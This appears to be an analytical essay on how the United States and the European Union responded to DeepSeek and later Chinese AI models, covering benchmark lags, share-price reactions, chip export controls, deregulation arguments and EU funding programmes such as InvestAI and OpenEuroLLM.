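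V4's weaknesses were clearest on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Both scored 96 per cent on problems from one mathematics competition. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it is less likely to have picked them to make V4 look bad.

In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspected CAISI of having a political agenda and pointed out that the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady gap where CAISI showed a widening one. Artificial Analysis has since moved closer to CAISI's view. In October 2026 it rebuilt the index so that 60 per cent of the score comes from questions that are private or have hidden answers. According to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), the best closed model's lead over the best open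 one grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also gives more weight to practical, multi-step tasks, so leaked questions may not explain the whole change.

Other testers found shorter lags. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the UK's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Two more recent estimates come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also published by Epoch AI, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka counted the days open models took to reach earlier closed models' scores. Most of the leading open models are Chinese.

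| Estimate | Date or period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 with American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Open models with closed models | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese models with American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
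| Barry | After August 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with closed models on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 93 days |

These lags do not show a trend because the testers compared different models on different tasks. In its own results, UK AISI did find that the lag had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months, its range for most of 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and measured how far models got through simulated attacks on computer networks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the most detailed network simulation. UK AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. It also warned that open models might not match the large jump in ability that closed models had made in April 2026.

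K3 had not matched that jump three months later. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on the same simulated network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, while the American models averaged 20 successes. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what customers could make them do.

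A lag in months can also make a large difference in ability look small when the leaders are improving fast. The four-month lag Epoch AI reports corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow to nine months, giving scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for K3.1 Pro. Less than a week later, Raschka estimated the lag at 93 days.

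None of these estimates supports the analysts' claim, reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), that K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the gap was about six months and noted that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If that is right, K3 alarmed people even though it was no better than the trend predicted.

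### Prestige, profits and publicity

In Barnhart's theory, a prestige race requires a challenger close in rank to the leader, a field on which the leader's standing rests, and an achievement that is exclusive, dramatic and easy to understand. All four models came from China and belonged to the same field, so only the third condition can explain why people reacted differently to R1.

R1 met those conditions best. Anyone could try the free app, see that it was more popular than ChatGPT, and understand the "$6 million" figure. R1 was also among the first models to match o1, and no earlier open model was as good. McKenna, like other reporters, attributed V3's cost to R1 and compared that figure with the reported cost of o1.

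V3 was about as good as models that American companies had been selling for months, and few people outside the industry used it. V4 was in much the same position. K3 partly met the conditions because it was the first Chinese model to lead a well-known ranking, but that ranking was a coding leaderboard, which means less to most people than an app on their phones.

The theory therefore puts the four releases in roughly the right order. However, it was developed to explain government spending, and share prices do not measure national pride, since an investor can sell Nvidia without caring which country is ahead. The political reactions are better evidence, though they were mostly words. After R1, Trump boasted that Americans were "always first", but he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. After K3, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that the United States could not risk slowing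 development with excessive regulation, but he had reasons to oppose regulation that were unrelated to national pride.

Investors' behaviour is easier to explain as a revision of expected profits. On 27 January 2025 they sold shares in companies that would lose if AI needed less equipment and electricity. Shares in Apple and Meta, which stood to gain from cheaper models, rose. Meta was also one of the biggest spenders on AI, so its rise contradicts Albergotti's description of the selling as hitting every public company betting heavily on AI.

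The same explanation fits K3 even better. Two of the companies whose shares fell most were Moonshot's Chinese competitors Z.ai (28 per cent) and MiniMax (16 per cent). If investors had been reacting to Chinese success in general, these shares should have risen. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers gained the following Monday because investors expected fiercer competition between models to increase spending on infrastructure. Investors had drawn the opposite conclusion in January 2025.

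K3 may also have been a greater threat than R1 to companies that sell models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claimed that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 could do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but the difference between the models helps explain why concern had moved from Nvidia's sales to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic. One analyst estimated that K3 had taken $314 billion off the two companies' value, but neither had publicly traded shares, so the loss could not be observed in the market.

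Expected profits do not explain the timing of the 2025 fall in share prices. Investors who cared about the cost of training could have sold in December 2024, when DeepSeek published it. R1 then showed that a cheap base model could be turned into a reasoning model as good as o1, but that was also public for a week before the fall.

Albergotti blamed the media for the panic, which he called a "mass hallucination". He described how alarming claims spread through news reports and social networks over the weekend, while markets were closed. One journalist had written that DeepSeek could vaporise the technology companies' business model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later called the episode "a massive overreaction in the West", though his company was among those whose lead was in question.

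Publicity explains investors' delay in reacting much better than expected profits do. It explains less well which shares they sold, since a general panic would have lowered Apple and Meta shares too. Most likely, publicity made investors pay attention to facts they had ignored, and expected profits then determined which shares they sold.

The fall itself also became news. McKenna's article led with Nvidia's lost $600 billion, and Trump spoke about DeepSeek only after the market had closed. People who knew nothing about language models could see from a fall of that size that something important had happened. But the App Store ranking and Andreessen's post were already attracting attention before trading began, so the fall cannot have started the alarm. To measure how much it added to the alarm, someone would have to compare news coverage and trading hour by hour.

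Markets fell within a day of K3's release, without a similar build-up, perhaps because investors remembered R1 and reporters already had a name for this kind of event. thezvi thought many people wanted another DeepSeek moment, some to promote open models and others to argue against regulation. Those motives would make the comparison more likely regardless of a new model's capabilities.

### Whether later shocks are weaker

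Nvidia's loss after K3 was about a fifth of its loss after R1, which suggests that investors had become harder to frighten. But the Nasdaq Composite, which is dominated by technology companies, fell by just over 3 per cent on 27 January 2025, and the narrower Nasdaq 100 fell by 2.7 per cent on 17 July 2026. Investors seem to have worried less about chips but almost as much about technology shares as a whole. Vedomosti's report also listed high share prices and fatigue with AI among the causes in July, so K3 was probably not responsible for the whole fall.

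Investor reactions did not weaken steadily with each release. Investors ignored V3, panicked over R1, largely ignored V4 and sold again after K3. If repetition alone explained the muted reaction to V4, the reaction to K3 should have been weaker still.

Political concern has outlasted Nvidia's losses. Qian argued in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many Americans were "still living in the DeepSeek shock", and that they worried about China's electricity, engineers or data even when tests showed its models months behind. In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee compared Chinese open models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which American networks had bought because it was cheap and later paid billions to remove. As more businesses use a rival's models, fear of depending on them can grow without any surprise.

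Four releases provide little evidence about why R1 caused a shock when other models did not. R1 differed from V3 in its ability, app, publicity and timing, so comparing the two cannot isolate one cause. The choice of cases is also biased, since K3 attracts study because people called it a DeepSeek moment. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 impressed Silicon Valley in June 2026 and was the strongest open model UK AISI had tested on cyber tasks, but it did not get that label. A fair test would rate every strong Chinese release for visibility and novelty before looking at how share prices moved afterwards.

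## How Washington used DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, as Nvidia's shares were falling, David Sacks posted that DeepSeek's R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO". He meant Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump had revoked a week earlier. The post appears in Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article on how rivalry with China is used to argue against regulation. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on the day it happened, so R1 cannot have been the reason for it. Others in Washington also cited DeepSeek as new evidence for decisions they had already made.

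### A test for what DeepSeek caused

DeepSeek probably caused a measure if the measure came after the panic of 27 January, the people who proposed it cited DeepSeek, and it departed from what they had already planned. The third condition matters most, because politicians can cite a famous event in support of almost any proposal. This test can miss cases where DeepSeek influenced officials who did not say so, or where it only strengthened an existing plan.

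| Date | Measure | Status | Did its authors cite DeepSeek? | Did it depart from earlier plans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Repeal of Biden's AI order | Took effect | Only afterwards | No, Republicans had promised it |
| 21 January 2025 | Stargate | Private venture | Only afterwards | No, it preceded the panic |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179, calling for a plan to secure American "dominance" in AI | Took effect | No | No, it completed the repeal |
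| 29 January 2025 | Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China | Proposed | Yes | Yes, in its scope |
| From January 2025 | Individual agencies' bans on DeepSeek | Took effect | Yes | Partly, since Chinese telecoms firms had faced similar bans |
| February to June 2025 | Bills against DeepSeek on government devices and in federal contracts | Proposed | Yes | Partly, for the same reason |
| April 2025 | Restriction on sales of H20 chips to China | Took effect, then lapsed within months | Not in the reason Nvidia reported | No, it extended earlier controls |
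| 8 May 2025 | Senate hearing, "Winning the AI Race" | No legal effect | Its announcement cited China in general | No |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Government policy | It referred to Chinese models in general | No, the January order had called for it |
| Late 2025 | Limits on DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' systems | Enacted by Congress | Yes | Partly |
| July 2026 | Ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies | Took effect | Yes | Partly |

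Senator Josh Hawley's bill most clearly meets all three conditions. His office linked the bill to DeepSeek's release and the fall in technology shares in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). The bill would have banned trade in AI technology with China, joint research with Chinese companies, and American investment in Chinese AI. Trump had just welcomed the chance to copy DeepSeek's methods, whereas Hawley wanted to keep Chinese technology out. The bill had no cosponsors and no companion in the House when Inside Global Tech published *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025) on 4 February.

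In a weak sense, DeepSeek also caused the bans on its own products. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* lists bans by the Defense Information Systems Agency in January 2025 and the Commerce Department in March. In June, members of both parties proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would have created a list of AI systems linked to foreign adversaries and barred federal agencies from using them in most circumstances. FedScoop's *Congress seeks ban on government use of foreign adversary AI* described it as the latest of several such bills.

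The Department of Homeland Security issued the broadest ban in late July 2026 and published it that October. It covers civilian agencies and includes other companies' products built with DeepSeek. According to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, the department worried that DeepSeek kept users' data on servers in China, where the authorities could obtain it. An agency that ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers would avoid that risk. The department also said the models might contain malware, but TechRadar's account of the department's evidence mentions only security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

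These worries would apply equally to a mediocre Chinese chatbot. DeepSeek's popularity made them urgent, but the bans responded to possible spying and do little to regain a technological lead.

DeepSeek's role in the chip restriction of April 2025 is harder to determine. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of H20s ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, and officials had already tightened the controls in 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek may still have influenced the decision, since the Select Committee was about to publish its accusations about the company's chips. DeepSeek's role in the Action Plan is also unclear. Before the market fell, Trump had given his advisers 180 days to write the plan, but DeepSeek may have affected what they put in it, including its support for American open models.

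None of these measures created a large public programme. After Sputnik, Congress authorised a space agency and spent $1 billion on education. The largest sum linked to DeepSeek, the $500 billion for Stargate, was private money.

### Opposite lessons from one model

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025), published two days after the market fell, argued for tighter export controls on chips. Amodei denied that DeepSeek had made a leap. He estimated that it had produced a model close to American ones that were 7 to 10 months older, at a lower cost that fitted the usual decline. He attributed R1's more impressive appearance to reasoning models being new and still cheap to improve. He described a "crossover point" at which several companies could briefly build good reasoning models (quoted in PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*), and expected this period to end as the leading companies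 spent more.

His case for controls rested on his belief that AI better than almost everyone at almost everything might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. A Chinese company could smuggle tens of thousands, but hiding the purchase of millions would be much harder. If the controls held, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such systems. Even a temporary lead could then last, because the systems could help build better ones. He thought greater efficiency strengthened this argument, since it let a company with more chips do more with each one.

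Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued the opposite the same day, that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress because scarcity had taught Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Some of DeepSeek's work fits this, notably its method of working around the H800's slow connections between chips. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to their far larger stocks of chips. Greater efficiency would remove the American advantage only if additional computing power stopped being useful.

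Later evidence favours Amodei slightly. R1 followed o1 by about four months, while in May 2026 CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind. But other testers found shorter lags, and nobody knows how far behind DeepSeek would have been without controls. Researchers have reported numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. If they are right, the controls were poorly enforced, but Chinese developers still wanted the best American chips enough to evade them.

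By late 2026, critics had another argument that the controls had failed. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the controls with a law he voted for in 1998, which placed commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening with chips, and reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He argues that if American companies lose those customers, they also lose money for research.

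This argument assumes that Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia if Washington had let them. That became doubtful in 2026, when Washington allowed the sales and Beijing limited the imports. China's government evidently wanted domestic chips even when better foreign ones were available. The critics can reply that earlier controls created this preference. That is plausible, but it would mean that relaxing the controls now comes too late.

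Supporters of American open models concluded from DeepSeek's decision to publish its weights that users adopt models that are cheap and good, and that a country gains influence over those who build on its models. Two Republican committee chairmen stressed this point in November 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they found Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor all used Chinese models, and that no American open model matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance. They recommended wider bans on Chinese models in government and support for American alternatives.

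The best objection to competing with open models is that anyone can use them, including a rival. DeepSeek distilled R1 into American open models as well as Chinese ones. A developer also cannot recall published weights if someone later finds a dangerous capability in them, so releasing open models leaves less room for restraint than selling access does.

Sacks, who wanted lighter domestic regulation, argued that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies and that China would obviously not do the same to its own. But the order was in force when OpenAI introduced o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match with R1. The order's main reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a thirtieth of that, so an American company could have trained the same model without reaching the threshold. R1 was not evidence that the existing rules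 had caused the United States to lose its lead, though Sacks could reasonably worry about stricter ones to come.

He was also only partly right about China, which has regulated public AI services since August 2023. Developers there must undergo a security assessment and follow the state's content rules. These requirements apply to services offered to the public, so they burden research much less.

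These recommendations conflict because their advocates already held different positions, and each cited the fact about DeepSeek that supported their view, whether that was its need for chips, its efficiency, its openness or its nationality. Amodei began his essay by recalling that he had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. Sacks was defending a repeal that had already happened.

### The case against deregulating to win

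Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the argument for lighter regulation "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that, for national security, gaining a month on a rival outweighs any danger that safety rules could prevent. He argues that this view depends on three false assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation slows companies enough to matter, and that arriving first improves safety more than rushing reduces it.

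He cites Stanford University's figures for the gap between the best American and Chinese models as evidence against a lasting lead. The gap fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025 on a site where users compare chatbots, and from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024 on a standard test of general knowledge. The general knowledge result exaggerates the change, because the gap has to shrink when both sides approach full marks. Harder tests in 2026 showed larger differences. His broader claim that leads last months rather than years has held up much better.

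His use of the DeepSeek example is careless. He writes that DeepSeek matched o1 for $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, but he cites a web page from December 2024, before R1 existed. The $6 million was the cost of V3's final training run, and he concedes that the whole development probably cost far more. He could have dropped the comparison without harming his argument, since R1 matched o1 within months whatever it cost.

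If AI soon speeds up its own development, as Amodei expects, a lead of a few months could decide who stays ahead. Abiri's figures predate any such speedup, so they cannot settle whether a short lead matters.

His evidence that regulation imposes little burden is the weakest part of the article. He reports that IBM cut the time needed to clear data for use by about 60 per cent after adopting common standards, but IBM chose those standards for itself. He also cites a British scheme that lets financial companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Companies that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as others, though they may have been better to begin with. The median time for American drug reviews fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after 1992. That suggests a better-funded regulator can work faster, but also that the earlier reviews caused real delay.

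Abiri should have left out the survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors called clear rules the main spur to growth. He introduces it as early data from "AI-specific regulation", but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He is more convincing when he concedes that bad regulation can be very expensive, citing an estimate that American banking rules passed after the 2008 financial crisis added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs. His conclusion that the design of a rule matters more than its existence is sensible, and it holds even if regulation costs money.

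He points out that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while Chinese regulators assessed it. Elsewhere he writes that most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Both may be true at different times. Baidu's delay supports his claim that China accepts delay for the sake of control, but the faster approvals suggest that the delay soon became short.

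Abiri orders the dangers by when they might arrive: first cyberattacks and mass disinformation, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Because capabilities spread quickly, a country that races without safeguards also gives its adversaries what it builds. The argument is strong for dangers that a country creates for itself, such as losing control of its own systems or publishing a model that helps terrorists. It is weaker for foreign models, because American rules cannot prevent a Chinese company from releasing something dangerous. Preventing that would require other governments to adopt similar rules, and Abiri admits that rivalry has reduced most international agreements to statements of principle.

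His record of political arguments is the most useful part for judging DeepSeek's influence. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg prepared notes for a Senate appearance warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2023 a technology trade group told senators that too much regulation would give an advantage to "authoritarian nations". Ted Cruz repeated an already established argument when he announced the May 2025 hearing and urged Americans to beat China through innovation, not "European-style regulations". Two weeks after the hearing, the House voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters again warned of losing to China, but the measure did not become law.

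### From restricting chips to selling them

American chip policy soon went against Amodei's advice. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales about three months after stopping them. In December 2025, less than a year after calling DeepSeek a wake-up call, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. That chip computes nearly seven times as fast as the H20 and is better than the H800s used for R1.

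Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions attached to the permission. A rule published on 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with a review of each application. Nvidia could send China at most half as many of the chips as it supplied to American customers, and an American laboratory had to test them first. The government also collected a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the United States.

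Few H200 chips reached China at first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Chinese restrictions were part of the reason. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that China was approving deliveries individually and that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

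Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the three months to 25 October. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Even at $20,000 each, those would have cost $12 billion, so either Reuters's count is too high or most of the sales appear elsewhere in Nvidia's accounts.

Policy tightened again on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect restricting the rental of American chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give such a company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. By Nvidia's specifications, that is about 760 H200s. The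 cluster that trained V3 would be nearly three times the limit, while the 512 chips that DeepSeek apparently used for R1's final runs would fall below it. The rule also formally repealed Biden's plan to limit chip exports worldwide, which Trump's officials had already stopped enforcing.

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping even the chips it could legally sell to China, and gave no reason. It remained barred from selling its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips there.

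Congress wanted firmer limits. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three measures to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking machines. None had yet become law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

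Lawmakers had been working on the bills for months, and support grew after news reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. An analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* saw a clear increase in momentum afterwards. DeepSeek was not the immediate cause of this change, but it remained one of several examples in the argument because American officials have accused it of using Blackwell chips.

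### Whether Washington feared losing its lead

Washington's decision to allow sales of H200s to China is evidence against the simplest account of the American response, in which DeepSeek frightened Washington into a race. A government that feared losing its lead above all else would be unlikely to sell its rival better chips. In Grieco's terms, it would care a great deal about the gap between the two countries and refuse a sale that benefited China more than the United States.

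Officials did give an explanation consistent with wanting to stay ahead. Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", presumably because Chinese customers would stay dependent on it and their purchases would help fund Nvidia's next chips. The ban on Blackwells and the limit on quantity fit this reasoning. Less strategic motives could also explain the decision to allow sales. The tariff raised money, Trump was negotiating with Xi Jinping, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* described the permission as a sign of Huang's close relationship with the president. The public record does not show which of these mattered most.

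Washington was also divided over chip controls. In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Members of Congress from both parties kept trying to restrict sales that Trump had approved. Congress was more afraid of losing the lead than the president was. By November 2026 the administration itself was divided. That month the Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and ordered its new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interpreted that unusual statement as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

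The administration's two positions are difficult to reconcile. It opposed regulation on the grounds that the United States could not risk slowing down, yet when it approved H200 sales to China, it accepted faster Chinese progress in exchange for money and influence. Either policy might be defensible, but a government willing to give up part of its lead for commercial reasons could also do so for safety.

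## How the European Union responded: InvestAI, OpenEuroLLM and a "European DeepSeek"

European officials mostly treated DeepSeek's success as good news. In the days after the market fell, Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, said it showed that "the race for AI is far from being over". Americans had worried about losing their lead, but the EU was already behind, and R1 suggested that latecomers could catch up for much less money than most people had assumed.

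### Why Europeans heard encouragement

Money was Europe's most obvious weakness. Venture capitalists invested nearly $100 billion in American AI companies in 2024 and about $15.8 billion in European ones, according to The Star's *DeepSeek gives Europe's tech firms a chance to catch up* (2025). Stargate then seemed to make the frontier even harder for Europe to reach. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thought R1 made a mockery of the idea that the next generation of AI would need a trillion dollars (Barfield and Fichou, *DeepSeek shock shows Europe not out of AI race*, 2025).

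European start-ups that built products on other companies' models also stood to gain from DeepSeek's low prices. The Star reported that DeepSeek charged $0.014 for a million tokens of input, compared with OpenAI's $2.50. That price applied only to text DeepSeek had recently processed and could reuse. New text cost $0.14, which was still about an eighteenth of OpenAI's price.

Some officials also resented being told that they had already lost. *Europe tries to close the large gap* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports the view of a French official who was helping to organise an AI summit in Paris that February. The official said that some companies wanted people to believe it was "game over", and that the news from China had proved them wrong.

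Semafor's *European AI firms encouraged by DeepSeek* (2025) noted the contrast with Washington within two days of the market fall. Barnhart's theory of prestige races helps explain this contrast. Europe's standing, unlike America's, did not depend on leading in AI, so R1 did not diminish it.

Whether Europe gained ground depends on which country it is compared with. European developers could use DeepSeek's published model and methods, which brought them closer to the best American companies, but China had now produced a model as good as o1 and Europe had not. The South China Morning Post's *As US and China dominate AI race, where is Europe's answer* (2025) described DeepSeek as having widened Europe's gap. *AI from Germany* (Lüber, 2025) quotes Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the German digital industry association, as saying that it was time to "stop warming up" and get on with the race.

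European research institutes were more measured, and few were alarmed. In *A “DeepSeek Moment”?* (March 2025), Pajot described R1 as an improvement on existing technology and doubted the company's figures, but he thought R1 called into question an economic model based only on acquiring more computing power. He considered the competition far from zero-sum and recommended open innovation. CEPS's *Get over the DeepSeek Panic* (2025) argued that the panic revealed more about people's assumptions than about the model.

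Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, made the encouraging argument without mentioning DeepSeek. In a statement on 29 January about the EU's economic plans, von der Leyen (2025) promised an AI strategy and access to supercomputers for companies. She based her plans on a report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published four months before R1. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, in Paris on 11 February, she rejected the idea that Europe was late, saying the race was "far from over" and leadership "still up for grabs". Regnier had used almost the same words about DeepSeek, so the episode probably affected how von der Leyen made her case.

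### What was in the €200 billion

Von der Leyen used the Paris speech to launch InvestAI, which she said would help raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Private companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of this through a separate group, the European AI Champions Initiative, and InvestAI would add €50 billion. Von der Leyen gave no date by which the private money had to be spent. For comparison, Alphabet and Amazon alone were planning to invest about $175 billion in 2025.

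The €200 billion included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", very large computing sites for training AI models. Each would have about 100,000 of the latest chips, around four times as many as the "AI factories" the EU was already building. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) compared the partnership to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries share.

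The €20 billion fund was to include private money, which the Commission planned to attract by taking on some of the investors' risk. Suppose the EU provided €20 of every €100 and agreed to bear the first losses. If the €100 investment lost €15, the private investors would lose nothing, and if it lost €30, they would lose €10. The Commission did not publish such proportions, but this is how a small amount of public money can support a much larger fund.

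Very little of the initial EU contribution was new money. The Commission said the money would come from existing programmes, including Digital Europe and Horizon Europe, which fund technology and research. National governments could add money from their share of the EU's regional development funds. Moving money from other digital projects to gigafactories would increase spending on AI without increasing the EU's budget.

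The EU had announced a separate €10 billion for AI factories, under a programme that began in January 2024. Von der Leyen told the summit that the EU had set up 12 of these in a few months, but the Commission announced that day that it had named seven and would "soon announce the next five".

The gigafactory budget was large by DeepSeek's standards. Split evenly, it came to €5 billion per site, or €50,000 per chip. That money also had to cover buildings and power connections unless other investors contributed more. Each site would have nearly 50 times as many chips as the cluster that trained V3. Even if those chips were no faster than DeepSeek's, a site could in theory repeat the V3 training run in about 28 hours.

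DeepSeek probably did not cause InvestAI, by the test applied above to American measures. The initiative came after the panic, but neither the speech nor the announcement cited DeepSeek, and both presented the gigafactories as a larger version of an existing programme. Von der Leyen's statement of 29 January mentioned AI factories but not gigafactories. If something raised her ambitions in the following two weeks, Stargate is at least as likely a reason as DeepSeek.

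### From announcement to construction

The Commission then invited proposals for sites. By June 2025 it had received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 countries, though none of the applicants had committed to building anything. In September, seven months after the launch, von der Leyen said she would sign the first gigafactory pilot projects that day, according to investingLive's *EU's von der Leyen* (2025). She was still calling for a massive increase in public and private investment.

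Some European critics thought DeepSeek had weakened the case for building gigafactories. Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025) argued that such sites had become a riskier investment because, by mid-2024, adding data and computing power to the first stage of training was bringing smaller improvements. Developers were turning to cheaper later stages and to models that reasoned for longer, so a site designed to train enormous models could end up serving the wrong stage of development. IPS Journal's *Europe between DeepSeek and Trump* argued that European governments, like American companies, had assumed that bigger was better.

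The criticism is fair about the sites' design, because the Commission had said they would specialise in training "the most complex, very large, AI models". But DeepSeek did not show that Europe could do without computing power, since its research had needed far more of it than V3's final training run. Von der Leyen also wanted start-ups to compete on their ideas rather than on how many chips they could afford, which remains a good reason for public computing sites even if models become cheaper to train.

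The Commission also began paying more attention to the models themselves. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced that a group led by the Italian company Domyn had won its Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The group is to build an open-source frontier model that works in all 24 official EU languages. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said that month that the EU was unlikely to buy shares in AI laboratories, an idea the Trump administration was considering. The Commission had, however, been willing to use equity to fund gigafactories.

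### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM, a publicly funded project to build open language models, at first looked like Europe's direct reply to DeepSeek. It started work on 1 February 2025, five days after the market fell. Two days later, The Next Web's *European AI alliance unveils LLM alternative to Silicon Valley and DeepSeek* (2025) presented it as a challenge to both.

The project began well before R1. EuroAccess' *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning* gives 29 February 2024 as the opening date of the competition for funding and 29 May as the deadline, almost eight months before R1 appeared. The European Commission's *Info session* advertised an information day for applicants on 5 March. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, who coordinates the project, also said that preparation began in February 2024, according to All Global News' *Open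 Source LLMs and Europe's Digital Sovereignty*.

Twenty organisations take part in OpenEuroLLM, including universities, supercomputing centres and companies such as AMD Silo AI of Finland and Aleph Alpha's research arm in Germany. They intend to build a family of models that cover every official EU language and comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Businesses and public bodies could adapt the models for their own use. AIwire (2025) put the total budget at €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the Digital Europe programme. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* gives the EU contribution as €20.65 million.

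The budget was about seven times what DeepSeek said V3's training run cost, but a small fraction of what DeepSeek's hardware probably cost. The table uses an exchange rate of $1.04 to the euro, roughly the rate in early 2025.

| Item | Amount | Multiple of V3's run | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's official training run | $5.6 million | 1 | Chip time at an assumed rental price |
| OpenEuroLLM | $39 million | 7 | About three years of work by 20 organisations |
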